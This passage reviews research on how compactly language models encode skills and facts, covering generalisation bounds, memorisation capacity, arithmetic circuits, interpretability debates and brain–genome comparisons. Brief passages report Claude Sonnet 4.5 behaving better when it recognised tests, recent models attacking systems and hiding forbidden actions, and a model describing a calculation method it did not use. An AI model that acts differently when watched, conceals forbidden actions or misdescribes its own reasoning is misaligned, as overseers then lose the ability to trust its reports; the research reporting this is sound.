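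However, these numbers are enough to describe the task only to somebody who already has RoBERTa, much as a page reference is enough only for a reader who has the book. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers, and so did models that had trained on text for longer. That makes sense for an adjustment, because a model that already contains more needs less added. Urdshals and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how a task's intrinsic dimension relates to the complexity of the whole model.

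Adjustments can be even smaller with reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion weights on school-level maths problems. By changing just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, they raised its score to about 91%. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the starting score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results table, which lists 76.0% for a smaller model. When they trained on harder problems, changing 13 numbers raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2%.

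Imitating written solutions worked much less well with so few numbers. The researchers suggest that a worked solution contains many details of wording that the model tries to copy, whereas a reward based on whether the answer is right provides at most one bit per attempt. They also mention that Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems. Either way, 26 bytes is too small to hold a whole method for solving maths problems, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

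### Guarantees from short descriptions

Goldblum and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both drew guarantees about new data from short descriptions. In the simplest form of such a guarantee, if we can describe a model in C bits, including the bits that mark where the description ends, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of independent training examples, and Δ is the range of possible losses on one example. Such a limit is called a generalisation bound. It is useless for a language model if it is higher than the loss from random guessing.

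Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first useful bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted each document as one example, because the words within a document depend on each other. Their main model was a GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Random guessing would give a loss of 15.62 bits per token, and ordinary training reduced the loss on new text to 4.35. But the weights took so many bits to describe that the formula could only guarantee a loss below 70.76.

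Lotfi and colleagues therefore trained the network in compressed form from the start. As in the fine-tuning experiments, a short list of numbers determined all changes to the weights, but this time the starting weights were random. The guarantee improved to 12.12 bits. Larger versions, with up to 849 million weights, had slightly better guarantees.

This proves that a GPT-2 with a short description can learn patterns that hold beyond its training text, but not that an ordinary GPT-2 has a short description. The compressed model's actual loss on new text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. At least with this method, compression removed most of what ordinary training achieves.

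*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for models that still work well. It counts every token as a data point, following *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). There are far more tokens than documents, so the formula allows a much longer description of the model. In the paper's worked example, the model has 3 bits per weight and trains on 20 tokens per weight. Its training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and its guaranteed loss is about 2.6 bits higher, which is still far better than guessing.

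This model's description takes up 0.15 bits per training token, so the model can't simply have stored the text. But the guarantee applies only to new next words in contexts from the training data, not to entirely new documents.

### How many facts fit into a weight

Bounds and coefficients don't distinguish bits that store a date of birth from bits that store a method of addition. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers on biographies of invented people to measure how much room facts take up. Each person had a random date of birth, birthplace, university, subject and employer. The date was one of 67,200, which takes about 16 bits to specify, and the other items bring the total to about 47 bits per person. No pattern connects these items, so the model has to store them.

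After seeing each fact 1,000 times in various wordings, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, or one person's details in roughly two dozen weights. This was true for models of many sizes and even for transformers without multilayer perceptrons. After 100 repetitions, they stored 1 bit per weight. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits of facts, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

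Real models probably store less, because much of their training text is not worth remembering. In one experiment, only one token in eight came from useful biographies, and with 100 repetitions the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When a special token was added at the start of each useful passage, capacity fell by only a factor of 2.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings of tokens and found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. These figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per weight, so capacity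 depends heavily on what the network has to store and how it trains.

Even the highest of these figures is small compared with modern training data. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits. Even if only 2 bits of each token were unpredictable, the model could store fewer than one token in a thousand verbatim.

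When Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on real text, the networks memorised particular passages until the data exceeded their capacity, and only then began to improve on new text. A network without room to store each passage separately may have to store what the passages have in common. Kirsch and colleagues' transformers made a similar change when they had too many training tasks to memorise.

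These experiments show how much a network *can* memorise. They don't show what share of a working model's weights it uses for facts.

### Removing what the model has memorised

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for that division in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights and public training data. They split the weights of some of its multilayer perceptrons into components and estimated each component's curvature, meaning how sharply the average loss rises when that component changes.

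A component that serves many texts has high curvature, because changing it raises the loss on all of them. A component that helps the model recite a single passage matters a great deal for that passage and hardly at all for others, so its average curvature is low. Merullo and colleagues deleted the components with the lowest curvature from three of the later layers, keeping enough of the others to preserve 60% of the total curvature. They then repeated a range of tests:

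| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still reason and find answers in a text, but it had lost some facts and could recite very little. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but only slightly for naming a country's largest city.

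The arithmetic result is the most surprising. In one example, the model had to add up the sheep in three cities. It wrote the same correct steps before and after the deletion, ending with 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model answered 260 and the edited one answered 220.

A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may rely on a bag of heuristics, adding together the outputs of many narrow rules. Merullo and colleagues point out that it could also have a precise general procedure that is easily disrupted. The circular method of addition that Nanda and colleagues found would be a candidate, since small errors in an angle can change the answer. So low curvature doesn't prove that a component stores facts, and the ability to plan a calculation seems partly separate from the ability to carry it out.

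The experiment also shows a weakness in measures based on average loss. Deleting the components raised the loss on ordinary text by only about 0.18, but it removed nearly all the recitation and up to a quarter of the recall. Urdshals and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by 0.5 when they rounded the weights, so a model could lose many rare facts and still count as successfully compressed under their method.

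### A small core in a large store?

Some researchers suspect that a language model consists of a small reasoning core and a large store of facts. If so, better training methods should be able to fit the reasoning into fewer weights, but not the facts. For example, storing the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits if it could be any of 500 years, and no training method can derive that year from anything else.

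Li (2026) tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Among 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights, which accounted for 91% of the variation. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token.

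Li found no sign that newer models knew more of these facts than older models of the same size. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that capability per weight on standard benchmarks doubles about every three and a half months, so a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023.

This is good evidence that rare facts take up space in a model that better training can't reduce. The test itself partly creates the relation with size, though, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. That filter doesn't explain why newer models showed no clear advantage. The evidence that reasoning procedures can be compressed is weaker. Small models may have caught up on benchmarks partly because companies now train them on similar problems, which doesn't necessarily shorten their reasoning procedures.

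Engineers have also begun to design models that separate facts from procedures. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) proposes a small model for common knowledge and reasoning, with a large bank of extra weights for rare facts. For each text, the system fetches only the few relevant parts of the bank. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact recurrent model that does well on maths benchmarks but memorises fewer facts than models trained on trillions of tokens. The paper proposes adding an outside store of knowledge, which the model does not yet have.

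These systems suggest that a model can reason fairly well without storing many rare facts, but their cores still contain common knowledge and language. The core also doesn't seem to reach its full ability at a small size. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models after all the weights of each had been trained on the same maths problems. The model with 3.1 billion weights averaged 48.0% on the six benchmarks, and the one with 7.6 billion averaged 55.2%. The larger model may have contained more mathematical knowledge or better procedures for using it.

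A core of 3 billion weights would be small compared with a model of a trillion weights. But even at one bit per weight, it would contain 3 billion bits, about 6,000 times as many as a training script of half a million bits. Some of the core's bits must still encode facts, and nobody has measured how many.

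## What has been found inside large language models

The language model that Merullo and colleagues edited could still plan a sum but sometimes got the answer wrong. Their experiment did not show how such a model calculates. Arithmetic is a good test case for the argument from generality because it has a short method that always works, which children learn at school. If training tends to find simple procedures, we would expect it to find one here.

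### Tracing a subtraction through a model

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the procedure that four openly available language models use to do arithmetic: two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic and used prompts as short as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it must produce the whole answer in one step.

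To find the parts that matter, they used a method called activation patching. They first ran a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the output of every component. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" and swapped in one component's recorded output. If the model became less confident of 158 and more confident of 38, that component plays a part in the calculation. They repeated the test for every multilayer perceptron and every attention head. (A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, and each one is a head.)

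In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the perceptrons in the second half of the model's 32 layers computed an answer from them. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of every other component with its average over many sums. The model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave to the right answer.

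They then patched the perceptrons' individual units, or neurons. About 200 neurons in each layer (1.5%) were enough to get the arithmetic right, or 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each of the four operations. Roughly 45% of the neurons that were important for one operation were unimportant for the other three.

### A bag of heuristics

Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the answer leaves a certain remainder, when its digits fit a pattern, or when the two inputs are the same. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such rule.

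No single rule gives the answer, but their combined effects do. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a bag of heuristics. For a simplified example, suppose that four rules apply to 226 − 68 and that each adds one point to certain answers. The first adds a point to answers from 150 to 180, the second to answers from 140 to 165, the third to even answers, and the fourth to answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 gets all four points.

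Results from deleting neurons support their account. When they removed every neuron that follows a particular rule, accuracy on the sums to which that rule applies fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other sums. The model still got many sums right because other rules favored the right answer. A shortage of rules doesn't explain the mistakes the intact model made, since the sums it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, although these neurons pushed somewhat less in total toward the correct answer.

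Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a language model switches from memorising to a general method, as Nanda and colleagues' network did. They examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000, and found no switch. The final set of neurons built up gradually, and at each stage these neurons accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule-following neurons contributed. Deleting 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

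By a very rough estimate, this bag of rules is about 100,000 bits long. Each of the 3,200 neurons for addition needs about 20 bits for the two ends of a range and perhaps another 10 for the type of rule and its strength. A table of all the additions with answers up to 1,000 has about half a million entries and would take 5 million bits, while a program for school addition needs a few hundred bits. By this estimate, the model has compressed addition a great deal, but its method is still hundreds of times longer than the one children learn, and it is less reliable.

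The input format may be part of the reason. School addition works digit by digit, but Llama 3 never receives the digits of a number separately. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which split numbers into digits might calculate differently. They also defined the types of rule by looking at the neurons, so the list reflects patterns that people can recognise.

### Circles and parallel paths

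Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a different account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), although two of their models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were the same. They found that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and also along a line that tracks size. They propose that the models add by combining angles, much as the clock algorithm does for modular addition.

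In the sum 36 + 59, 36 lies at six tenths of a turn on the circle with period 10, and 59 lies at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position shared by all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the two angles add up to 0.95 of a turn, which corresponds to 95 or a number close to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found good evidence that the models represent the sum in this form, but they could not identify the exact steps that produce it.

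Researchers at Anthropic traced the same sum through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced the model's perceptrons with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, and followed which features influenced which. The calculation ran along two parallel paths. One estimated the answer as somewhere near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the calculation the researchers traced.

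The circles, the two paths and the bag of heuristics conflict less than *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) suggests by listing the first two as alternatives to the third. A neuron that favours every answer ending in 5 has a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, so it could be reading a position on the circle with period 10. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 could be reading the line that tracks size. Anthropic's exact path resembles the first kind of neuron, and its approximate path resembles the second. In McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, networks combine rough clues in a similar way.

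Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circles but consider them only part of the mechanism, because many neurons follow other kinds of rules. Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons jointly carry out one procedure or their separate effects merely add up. The answer greatly affects the length of the description, because four circles and a line take only a few lines of code to specify. If they explain what most of the neurons do, the estimate of 100,000 bits is far too high. The models' mistakes don't settle the disagreement, because either a sloppy set of rules or a clean procedure with slightly inaccurate angles would cause errors.

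### The same calculation in symbols, words and code

A model that stored separate tricks for each kind of question might get a calculation right in one form and wrong in another. Language models show such gaps. On 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B was right 75.4% of the time when the problems were written in symbols, 96.9% when they were in Python code, and 65.3% when they were short word problems.

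Naganna and colleagues identified the important neurons for each form separately and found that the forms shared a core set. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer, while lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one form. When they kept only the shared neurons in the later perceptrons and left the attention heads and earlier layers unchanged, the model added and subtracted almost as well as before.

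In their most striking experiment, they took arithmetic problems that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

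Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures arise from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But most of the shared neurons for addition respond to properties of the answer. For sums in symbols, 808 of them matched patterns in the digits of the answer, compared with 222 for patterns in the digits of the inputs. Copying their activity from a successful run therefore copies much of the answer too, which makes the repair less surprising. The experiment shows that the model uses the same neurons to express an answer in all three forms, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model calculates the answer in the same way.

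Sharing still reduces the number of neurons needed, because three separate sets of rules would take up to three times as many. It also shows that a neuron can implement a narrow rule about numbers and still be useful in very different contexts.

### Comparing quantities with units

Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m? The exact method is to convert both to the same unit and compare. With logarithms to base 10, and metres as the common unit, this amounts to calculating

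log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04

Here 0.01 and 1 are the sizes of a centimetre and a metre. The result is negative and close to zero, so 1.2 m is larger, but only slightly.

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on thousands of such questions. The models did well when the two quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. A program that converted the units would not have this problem. The question about 110 cm is hard for a system that relies on cues, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit, so the cues disagree.

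To find out which cues the models use, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer over the other. These are the results for metric lengths and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Close comparisons are those in which one length is at most about 1.6 times the other:

| What the formula takes into account | Variation explained, all comparisons | Variation explained, close comparisons |
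|---|---|---|
| The exact difference after conversion | 69% | 2% |
| Both lengths after conversion | 69% | 4% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

For close comparisons, the two crude cues predict the model's preferences well, but the converted lengths predict almost nothing. When the researchers altered the model's internal vectors, changing the parts that correspond to the difference in numbers or in units shifted the answers more effectively than changing the parts that correspond to the alternatives.

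However, a model can use both heuristics and exact computation, so evidence for heuristics doesn't rule out exact computation. In Anthropic's account of how a model adds 36 and 59, one path is approximate and the other is exact. A model could also convert units imprecisely and combine the result with simpler cues, in which case most of its errors would occur when the quantities being compared are close.

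These experiments also examine answers that a model has to give without writing out any steps. If the model can first write "1.2 m = 120 cm", it only has to compare 110 with 120, which is easy. It can also write out a long addition digit by digit and use its internal rules only for the small steps. A system can therefore follow a short, exact procedure on the page even if no single pass through its layers contains one. Finzi and colleagues' looped networks benefited similarly from writing out intermediate rows.

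### Looking for a compact model of the world

Arithmetic is a narrow skill, so other researchers have asked whether transformers learn the compact laws behind broader kinds of data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. All these orbits follow from Newton's law of gravitation, a short formula in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

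To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small amount of data to output the force on each planet. They reasoned that a learner's assumptions become visible when it has to extrapolate from a few examples. Then they searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network seems to have relied on regularities that predict orbits well but don't carry over to forces.

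This is strong evidence against the idea that accurate prediction automatically produces a compact theory. However, the training task never required predicting forces. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. An astronomer who knew only Kepler's laws would also predict positions well and forces badly.

A transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also used many heuristics, according to 2024 work that Nikankin and colleagues mention. They add that heuristics are enough to predict legal moves reliably in such a game, but that no set of narrow rules is likely to cover all of arithmetic.

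Kumar and colleagues raised a related worry in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared small networks that draw the same picture by computing each point's colour from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The others learned by gradient descent to copy the finished pictures. In the bred network for a picture of a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. Comparable changes to the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They describe the trained network's representation as fractured, because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled, because it mixes up things that ought to be independent.

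The comparison shows that two networks can have almost identical outputs and very different internal organisation. As in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, gradient descent did not find a tidy solution. But each of these networks learned a single picture. A language model uses the same weights for a huge variety of tasks, which may favour reusable parts. The idea that large models are also fractured remains a hypothesis.

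### Parts that a model reuses

Language models contain short, general mechanisms. The best known is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If the invented name "Kamon Vialan" appears once in a story and "Kamon" appears later, an induction head raises the probability of "Vialan".

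Two attention heads in different layers work together to do this. The earlier head gives each token a record of the token before it, so "Vialan" carries the information that it followed "Kamon". When "Kamon" appears again, the later head attends to the token whose record matches it, "Vialan", and copies that token. The mechanism works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so it can't be a store of memorised pairs. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form quite suddenly early in training, at the same time as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

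*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that features can also be reused across languages. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, largely the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, while separate features determined the language of the answer. Anthropic also compared two models and found that the larger one shared a greater proportion of its features between languages.

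Both findings support the claim that training produces more than a collection of unrelated tricks, but they support different parts of it. An induction head is a simple procedure that can be stated in a sentence or two and applies to any text. Using one concept for three languages saves the model from storing it three times, but the model has a very large number of concepts, and each needs its own description.

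### Two laboratories change their aims

For several years, some researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability hoped to fully reverse-engineer a large model, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Two of the leading teams have now moved away from that goal.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, co-wrote the post. The team reports real but partial progress and says that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach", though it doesn't rule out that more time and investment would achieve it. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, more bluntly described the most ambitious version of the project as "probably dead".

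Disappointment with one tool, the sparse autoencoder, played a large part. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, chosen from a long list, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on these networks and made them more accurate, but it couldn't tell how much accuracy would be enough. The team had also predicted that a classifier built on a few such features would handle unfamiliar data better, but it generally didn't.

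The post also argues that incomplete understanding can be useful. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly dropped to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted an internal vector associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour returned in about 8% of cases. They needed to find one relevant direction among the model's vectors and could ignore nearly everything else. A commenter objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have justified their work by its expected uses.

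Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's team used to aim at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. Recent models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so somebody has to investigate why. The models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is less informative. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to obtain.

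Most of these reasons are about urgency and would apply even if a complete account were achievable in fifteen years. The two decisions show that skilled, well-funded teams did not find a simple description of a large model, but they don't show whether one exists.

### Whether the tools are at fault

Failure to understand a network is poor evidence that it is complicated, because even very small networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 weights and failed. At 32 bits per weight, that network takes up less than 14,000 bits, far less than an ordinary training script, so it is simple by any measure in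 bits.

The tools used to study large models may have made things look worse than they are. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the activity at one point in a language model with the output of a sparse autoencoder usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The features researchers were studying therefore left out much of what the model had learned, and studying several layers at once could lose even more.

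Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field adopted these tools because of a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI company, and helped start the study of individual neurons while at OpenAI. Early researchers found neurons that appeared to have several unrelated functions. The most famous, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. On that view, a neuron's combination of functions is arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network.

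Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Cammarata also trained versions whose sizes differed by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller networks stood for broader categories, such as cars in general, where larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the cause of uninterpretable neurons, the smaller networks should instead have mixed more unrelated concepts.

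The reported improvement in interpreting neurons is just as large for language models. Researchers on a project that Cammarata began at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by their most generous measure. Using newer tools on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, if responses above and below zero are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many odd combinations make sense when we watch them develop. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

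Other researchers have found evidence for the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also steered a model's behaviour with neurons about as well as with trained methods. A neuron with an arbitrary mixture of functions would be much less useful for these tasks.

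The essay describes itself as a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in MIT Technology Review. Hilton replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak responses and on what counts as one job.

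The choice of test data also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites another result from Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. The post adds that this research was originally meant to anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations. A small rise in average loss is weak evidence of how a model will behave in those situations, as Merullo and colleagues' experiment showed.

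If Cammarata is right that every neuron has a function somebody can name, the model would be much easier to understand, but it would not be simple. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million in all. If describing each neuron takes 100 bits, the complete list takes about 160 million bits, over 300 times as much as a training script of half a million bits. The list would still omit how the neurons interact.

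The tools can also mislead in the opposite direction, by finding order where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis produced a false finding of activity related to social emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that many popular interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with specific alternatives.

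The arithmetic studies meet this standard reasonably well, because they compared the effects of deleting or copying the chosen neurons with the effects of doing the same to random ones. These controls show that the chosen neurons matter for the task, but not that "a rule about answers between 150 and 180" is the best description of what a neuron does.

### Whether a simple structure would make a model understandable

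Some AI safety researchers argue that finding a simple structure inside a model would not amount to understanding the model. A system can have a simple fixed structure and a vast amount of learned content, and the content may account for nearly all of what the system can do.

Transformers already illustrate this. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues both use a standard description of the perceptron, which applies to every neuron in every layer:

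output = Σ (how strongly the input matches key i) × (value i)

The key is a list of weights that determines when neuron i responds, and the value is the vector that it then adds. This short formula is equally correct for a model that can produce text in ten languages and for one with random weights, so it can't explain the difference between them. That difference must lie in the millions of keys and values. We would learn more than the formula provides if we found that all the neurons follow simple rules, or that the model represents all numbers as points on circles, but most of the model's knowledge would still be left to describe.

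One response is that inscrutable content was inevitable. In the 1980s, engineers tried to build intelligent systems from logical rules that people could read, but systems that learn overtook these systems from the 1990s. If the world is as complicated as Lillicrap and Kording suppose, any capable system must contain an enormous amount of detail, whatever its design.

That argument explains why capable models are large, since they need to store many facts, but not why their contents are hard to read. A database with a billion labelled entries is also large, yet anyone can look up an entry and correct it. The argument is more convincing for skills such as judging a position in Go, where people can't put much of their knowledge into words and there may be no readable version to compare the model with.

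Others would accept a system that predicts events using a model of the world nobody can understand, as long as its values were separate and readable. But values refer to things in the world. An instruction not to harm people is only as clear as the system's concepts of harm and of a person, and those concepts belong to the part nobody can read. Ordinary training may not produce a clean division either. Merullo and colleagues found only a partial separation between recalled facts and reasoning, so engineers would probably have to design the system to keep its values separate from its predictions.

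## Brains, genomes and the dispute over an undiscovered simple algorithm

The human brain also learns language, mathematics and games, and it grows from a genome small enough to fit on a memory stick. Many researchers take this as proof that a compact recipe for general learning exists. Some also argue that the brain's recipe is simple, much better than the transformer's, and still undiscovered.

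### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each base pair is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the whole genome holds 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes.

A full list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the genome. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 150 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so stating where every synapse leads would take about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 680 terabytes. That is about 850,000 times the size of the genome, and adding a few bits for the strength of each synapse brings the ratio to about a million. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more. Most connections are local, but even if neurons could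 connect only to their nearest million neighbours, each target would still take 20 bits, and the list would be about 470,000 times as long as the genome.

The wiring therefore has to come from compact growth rules, chance and experience. Experience supplies plenty of bits. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, cites an estimate that one human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, the eye takes about 11 minutes to send as many bits as the genome holds, although many of the bits it sends are redundant.

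The genome holds far less information than the brain's wiring, but it is nearly 13,000 times as long as a training script of half a million bits. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), guessed that only about a megabyte of it is relevant, which would still be 16 times as long as the script. A genome also works only inside a living cell, whose machinery interprets it much as Python's interpreter runs microgpt. So the genome's size limits the length of the brain's recipe, but that recipe could still have far more built-in detail than a transformer has.

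The genome's limited size does rule out one popular comparison, in which evolution corresponds to a language model's training and babies inherit the result. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which no genome could hold. Even the structure in a trillion tokens of text, roughly estimated at 11 gigabytes, is about 14 times the size of the human genome. Evolution could have found a good architecture and good goals for learning, but it can't have stored that much knowledge in the genome.

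### How uniform the cortex is

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles much of perception, language and planning. Byrnes describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random.

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, holds a similar view. A review quoted by Mind Matters (2021) gives two of his reasons. The first is that the detailed circuits look remarkably similar throughout the cortex. The second is that the human cortex expanded within a few million years, probably too little time for evolution to produce many complex new abilities, but possibly enough to make more copies of an existing circuit.

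Experiments on ferrets add some support. In a study published in 2000, MIT researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed cells tuned to the orientation of lines, as the visual cortex does, though in a less orderly arrangement.

Other researchers doubt that one circuit is enough. *The atoms of neural computation* reports that nearly four decades after neuroscientists proposed a single repeated circuit, they still had no consensus on whether it exists. It also finds little evidence that uniform designs can account for everything the cortex does, even in simple mammals. The brain is even more varied outside the cortex. Animals rely mainly on the cerebellum to learn to blink at a tone that precedes a puff of air, and mainly on the amygdala to learn to fear a tone.

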